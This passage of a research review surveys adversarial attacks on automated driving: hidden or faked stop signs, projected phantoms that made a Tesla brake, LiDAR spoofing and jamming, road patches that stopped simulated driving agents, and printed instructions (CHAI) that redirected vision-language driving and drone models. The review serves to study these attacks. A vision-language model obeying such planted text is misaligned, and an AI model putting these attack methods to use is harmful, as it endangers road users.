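FTE does badly because it hid the sign in fewer than 14% of frames between 10 and 20 metres away. A car at 30 mph (48 km/h) covers that stretch in about three quarters of a second, which may be long enough for it to store the sign. SIB can also make a false sign appear, and the same calculation gives it 87.6% for that and 45.1% for hiding a sign. False signs weren't tested on the four cars, though, so the argument about them rests on the formula.

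The estimates depend heavily on how quickly a car stores a sign. The experiment showed that one second is enough but tried nothing shorter, so the researchers averaged over values from 0.05 to 1 second. For example, an attack might hide a sign in 90% of frames from a car that is travelling at 30 mph and can detect the sign from 30 metres. The formula gives this attack a 79% chance of success if storing the sign takes one second, but only about 1% if it takes 0.05 seconds. The formula also treats successive periods of that length as independent, which understates the chance of hiding a sign when misses come in long runs.

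Memory also doesn't explain which car was vulnerable. The only car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. Differences between the private detectors and the public ones used in their place probably matter at least as much as memory.

The slow test speed may have favoured the cars. At 5 mph, a car starting 50 metres away has 22 seconds to detect the sign once, but at 30 mph it has less than four. In the PASS tests of ShapeShifter, by contrast, the slowest speed was the most dangerous because the tracker in those tests deleted signs after a fixed time, a weakness that a car storing signs by location doesn't have.

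### A Tesla that braked for projected images

The best-known evidence that an attack can make a commercial car brake comes from *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020). Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues projected an image of a pedestrian onto the road in front of a Tesla Model X, and its Autopilot system braked. They also inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard for 125 milliseconds, and Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road.

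The two outcomes are different under the definitions used for simulator logs. The projected pedestrian slowed the car from 18 to 14 mph (29 to 23 km/h), according to Security Affairs. This is phantom braking caused by an attacker. The billboard sign caused a complete and unnecessary stop, but it's unclear whether this was an emergency stop because there is no record of how hard the car braked. These were demonstrations, so they give no rate to compare with the simulator results.

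At 30 frames per second, 125 milliseconds is about four frames, fewer than the six needed to start a tracker in Jia and colleagues' main settings. The Tesla's response fits their remark that deployed systems tend to use smaller thresholds.

Nassi and colleagues suspected that the Tesla followed a "better safe than sorry" policy, acting on the camera's detection even though its radar and ultrasonic sensors detected nothing. Under such a policy, sensor fusion would keep any object that even one sensor detects, but the researchers were guessing about private software. Tesla has since removed radar from its cars and changed the software many times, so the tests don't show how a current Tesla would respond.

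### Object memory in commercial cars

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test *ControlLoc* on any commercial system. They add that attacks of this kind have had limited effect on such systems, citing the earlier test of four cars. Ningfei Wang is first author of that study and joint first author of *ControlLoc*.

They are still concerned because Tesla's software, as they describe it, briefly remembers objects hidden behind something else. This resembles the tracker memory that *ControlLoc* exploits.

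That is a good reason to test a Tesla but weak evidence that the attack would work on one. *ControlLoc* requires inside knowledge of the target system, which an attacker would lack for a private one. A system with a memory for hidden objects might also reject a sudden sideways shift that Apollo's tracker accepts. Elsewhere in the paper, Ma and colleagues are less cautious and write that Tesla's wide use gives the attack "substantial real-world implications".

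The sign tests also don't settle whether the results hold for commercial cars, because they covered only attacks that hide signs. Such an attack has to work for the car's whole approach, but a hijack needs only a few frames. A longer memory might therefore protect a car from hiding attacks while making it more vulnerable to hijacks.

### Spoofing newer LiDARs

Attacks on LiDAR depend on the sensor as well as the software. For years, researchers tested these attacks almost entirely on one model, the Velodyne VLP-16. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) compared nine LiDARs, old and new. Some newer models vary the timing of their laser pulses, and others give the pulses a recognisable pattern, or fingerprint, so that the sensor can reject pulses from elsewhere. Manufacturers added both features to keep nearby LiDARs from interfering with each other.

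Using improved equipment, the researchers could inject more than 6,000 false points into the VLP-16's data, compared with about 200 in earlier work, and arrange them in a chosen shape such as a car or a person. But the VLP-16 was the only one of the nine sensors on which they could control the shape. Researchers behind earlier attacks had assumed this control was possible, including Cao, Xiao and colleagues, who made Apollo brake for a nonexistent obstacle in 2019. That false stop would therefore be much harder to reproduce on a car with a newer sensor.

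Removing objects depended less on the sensor. The best existing method failed on newer LiDARs, but Sato and colleagues found another that worked on many of them. It floods the sensor with pulses so that real reflections disappear among random points, and it doesn't require knowing the sensor's scanning pattern. The attack could remove more than 5,000 points from an area 10 metres square, enough to hide five cars.

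Newer sensors make it harder for attackers to create a ghost car, but attackers can still hide a real car from them. This shifts the balance from needless stops towards collisions, while tracker thresholds and sign memory have the opposite effect.

*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) cites evidence that existing defences against removal attacks can't reliably prevent failures such as a missed pedestrian. Individually, the jammed points look like ordinary reflections, so software can't recover the scene just by filtering them out.

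Detecting an attack should be easier, because the affected area as a whole looks random. The car could then slow down or stop, but an attack meant to cause a collision would cause an unnecessary stop instead. Such a stop would probably count as a minimal-risk stop in a simulator log.

### LiDAR attacks at road speed

Before 2025, researchers had demonstrated LiDAR spoofing only on targets that were stationary or moving at no more than 5 km/h, from at most 15 metres away. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues in 2025, describes an attack on the LiDAR of a car travelling at up to 60 km/h, starting from 110 metres away. A pedestrian stood two metres to the side of the lane on a private road. The attack aimed to hide the pedestrian from two newer LiDARs, the Livox Horizon and the Hesai AT128, which has pulse fingerprinting.

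The table gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h. The rates without an attack are not broken down by speed.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox, attacked | Livox, no attack | Hesai, attacked | Hesai, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
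| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |

The Livox result is strong. Sato and colleagues emphasise that the attack worked until the car was 20 metres away, which is its braking distance at 60 km/h without any reaction time. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², the car would need about 31 metres to stop. If it first detected a pedestrian in its path at 20 metres, it would hit them at roughly 42 km/h.

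For the Hesai, the paper reports a 50% success rate at 20 to 30 metres, but the Apollo 6.0 detector missed the pedestrian in 51% of frames at that distance without any attack, so the attack had no measurable effect there. The attack clearly worked further away, where the detector would otherwise have found the pedestrian. Missing a pedestrian in about half the frames at 20 to 30 metres is a safety problem even without an attacker.

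The researchers also created a ghost wall at 60 km/h, using an older LiDAR, the Velodyne VLP-32c. They injected about 1,000 false points when the wall was 20 to 30 metres ahead and concluded that hard braking would be inevitable. Stopping within 25 metres from that speed requires a deceleration of 5.6 m/s², even with no reaction delay, so a car that treated the wall as real would have to brake hard. But a person drove in all the high-speed tests, so no planner decided whether to brake.

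They also ran a test with driving software in control of a small development vehicle. It ran Autoware.AI 1.14.1, from the older generation of Autoware, and again used the VLP-32c. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres from an inflatable mock car. Under attack, it failed to detect the mock car and drove into it at up to 5 km/h. In a separate test, it drove at up to 15 km/h, stopped in front of a ghost wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted.

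This is rare physical evidence of both outcomes with complete driving software. The paper doesn't give the number of runs, so there is no rate to compare with those from the simulators. The stop also may not have been an emergency stop, because a car travelling at 15 km/h has to brake at 3.5 m/s² only if the obstacle appears within about 2.5 metres.

These tests are also far from demonstrating a crash at 60 km/h, though Sato and colleagues consider one very likely to be feasible. That seems reasonable for a car that relies on one vulnerable LiDAR, since the high-speed tests show that the attack can follow a moving sensor. A robotaxi also has cameras and radar, and may have private countermeasures. The researchers acknowledge this but doubt that sensor fusion is currently a sufficient defence. Extra LiDARs might help less than expected, because each part of the scene is probably covered by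 only one of them. Before publishing, the researchers informed companies that use LiDAR in their automated cars, but they tested none of those companies' vehicles.

### When there is no tracker or stop rule

*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* distinguishes two main kinds of end-to-end model. One is a single large model, such as a vision-language-action model, which combines images and text to choose an action. The other has specialised parts for tasks such as perception and planning, connected in one system.

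The first kind of model has no separate object list to corrupt, no set number of missed frames after which it drops a track, and no written rule about how much lane width the car needs. It may have some memory if it uses several past images, but an engineer can't look up how long that memory lasts.

An explanation of how errors spread therefore has to start from the model's output. An attack affects the car if it changes the model's plan, any ordinary code that runs after the model doesn't undo the change, and the change lasts until the car no longer has enough distance to stop. An attacker can design a pattern that makes the model output "brake" directly, without inventing or hiding an obstacle.

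The definitions of a collision and an unnecessary emergency stop still apply, because they depend on the simulator's record, not the car's software. Finding the cause is harder with an end-to-end model, because a single network has no place to insert the true object list, so the benign run is the main control.

### Patches that stopped three driving agents

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three complete driving agents and found that the code that runs after the model can determine the outcome of an attack. The agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, came from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for software that drives in the CARLA simulator. All three rely on camera images. Rails outputs steering, throttle and brake commands directly, while NEAT and TCP predict waypoints, a series of positions the car should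 pass through.

A PID controller, a standard type of feedback controller, turns the waypoints into commands. NEAT and TCP also have a GPS-based rule that makes the agent ignore the waypoints and steer towards the next target on the route if the waypoints point too far away from it.

Wong and colleagues assumed the attacker knew the neural network but not the controller or the rules. They placed a patch on the simulated road and left the agents' code unchanged. One type of patch was meant to stop the car, and another to steer it out of its lane.

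The stopping patches worked on all three agents, preventing the car from completing its route. Repeating the test three times with TCP gave the same result. The car drove normally with no patch, with a patch of random noise, and with a patch designed without allowing for the simulator's lighting. Since a fixed patch stays in view once the car has stopped, the same image presumably kept making the model brake. Unlike a hijacked tracker, which expires, this kind of stop could last until someone intervenes.

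The steering patches initially failed every time. They changed the network's output but had little effect on the commands sent to the car. When the researchers switched off TCP's GPS rule, its car left the lane. Switching off NEAT's rule wasn't enough, probably because of its controller. In at least 30% of the locations in the simulated town, the GPS rule alone made a steering attack on TCP impossible.

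The stopping patches probably worked despite the rule because it checks only direction. A car that has stopped in its lane is still pointing the right way, and none of the agents' described rules check whether it has a reason to stop. A similar rule for speed would be harder to write, because a car often has to stop for things that aren't on its route plan, such as pedestrians. The existing rule also has a drawback, since earlier research found that GPS-based rules can cause driving errors without an attack.

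The result fits the pattern in *ControlLoc*, where unnecessary stops were easier to cause than collisions, but the comparison isn't direct because Wong and colleagues never tried to hide an obstacle from the agents. They report no collisions and don't say how hard the cars braked. They tested stopping on one straight road and steering at two locations, and they switched off the simulator's lighting effects on the patch. Changing light on a real road might make the stopping patches less reliable. As far as Wong and colleagues know, none of the three agents runs on a deployed vehicle.

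*AD²* also tested end-to-end agents in a closed loop, but against less precise attacks. Two attacks degraded the camera images, one with blur caused by sound waves and the other with electromagnetic interference, and a third added ghost objects digitally. The attacker had no inside knowledge of the agents. Such attacks don't need the detailed control that a patch does, but it's harder to predict whether they will make a car stop or crash.

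### Driving models that read and reason

Vision-language models can read text in a scene, which gives attackers another possible way to trigger braking. *CHAI* (2025) places printed instructions where a camera will see them. The signs changed high-level decisions by DriveLM, a vision-language driving system, and by models that control drones. The highest success rate across three tasks, only one of which was driving, was 93%. This rate measures changed decisions, not collisions or stops. Printed signs also influenced the decisions of a small robotic vehicle, so the effect isn't limited to digital images.

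A car has to obey stop signs and the handwritten or temporary signs of people directing traffic, so ignoring all text wouldn't solve the problem. *CHAI* argues that the model has to judge whether an instruction makes sense given the car's situation. This test is much less definite than Apollo's rule about lane width, and a model applying it could stop for a fake sign that anyone could print, or drive past a real warning.

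*PhysPatch* (2025) uses patches instead of text and chooses places in the scene where someone could realistically attach them. An attack counts as successful if the model gives the answer the attacker wanted. This is a component-level result, so like the early stop-sign studies, it doesn't show how the attack affects the whole driving system.

*ReasonBreak* comes closer to measuring driving outcomes because the attacked model drives in a closed loop. Attacks on the planned trajectory succeeded in 72% of cases against the model Alpamayo 1 and 48% against its successor, Alpamayo 1.5. Attacks on the content of the model's reasoning succeeded in 48% to 62% of cases against Alpamayo 1 and 40% to 44% against Alpamayo 1.5. The newer model had additional reinforcement learning training, which may have made it more resistant.

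A changed trajectory may still be safe, so these percentages are not crash rates. The paper's "slowdown" attacks appear to slow the model's reasoning rather than the car. *Adversarial Flow Matching* is more useful for comparing collisions and emergency stops because it counts stalled cars separately, although that count includes cars that roll gently to a halt.
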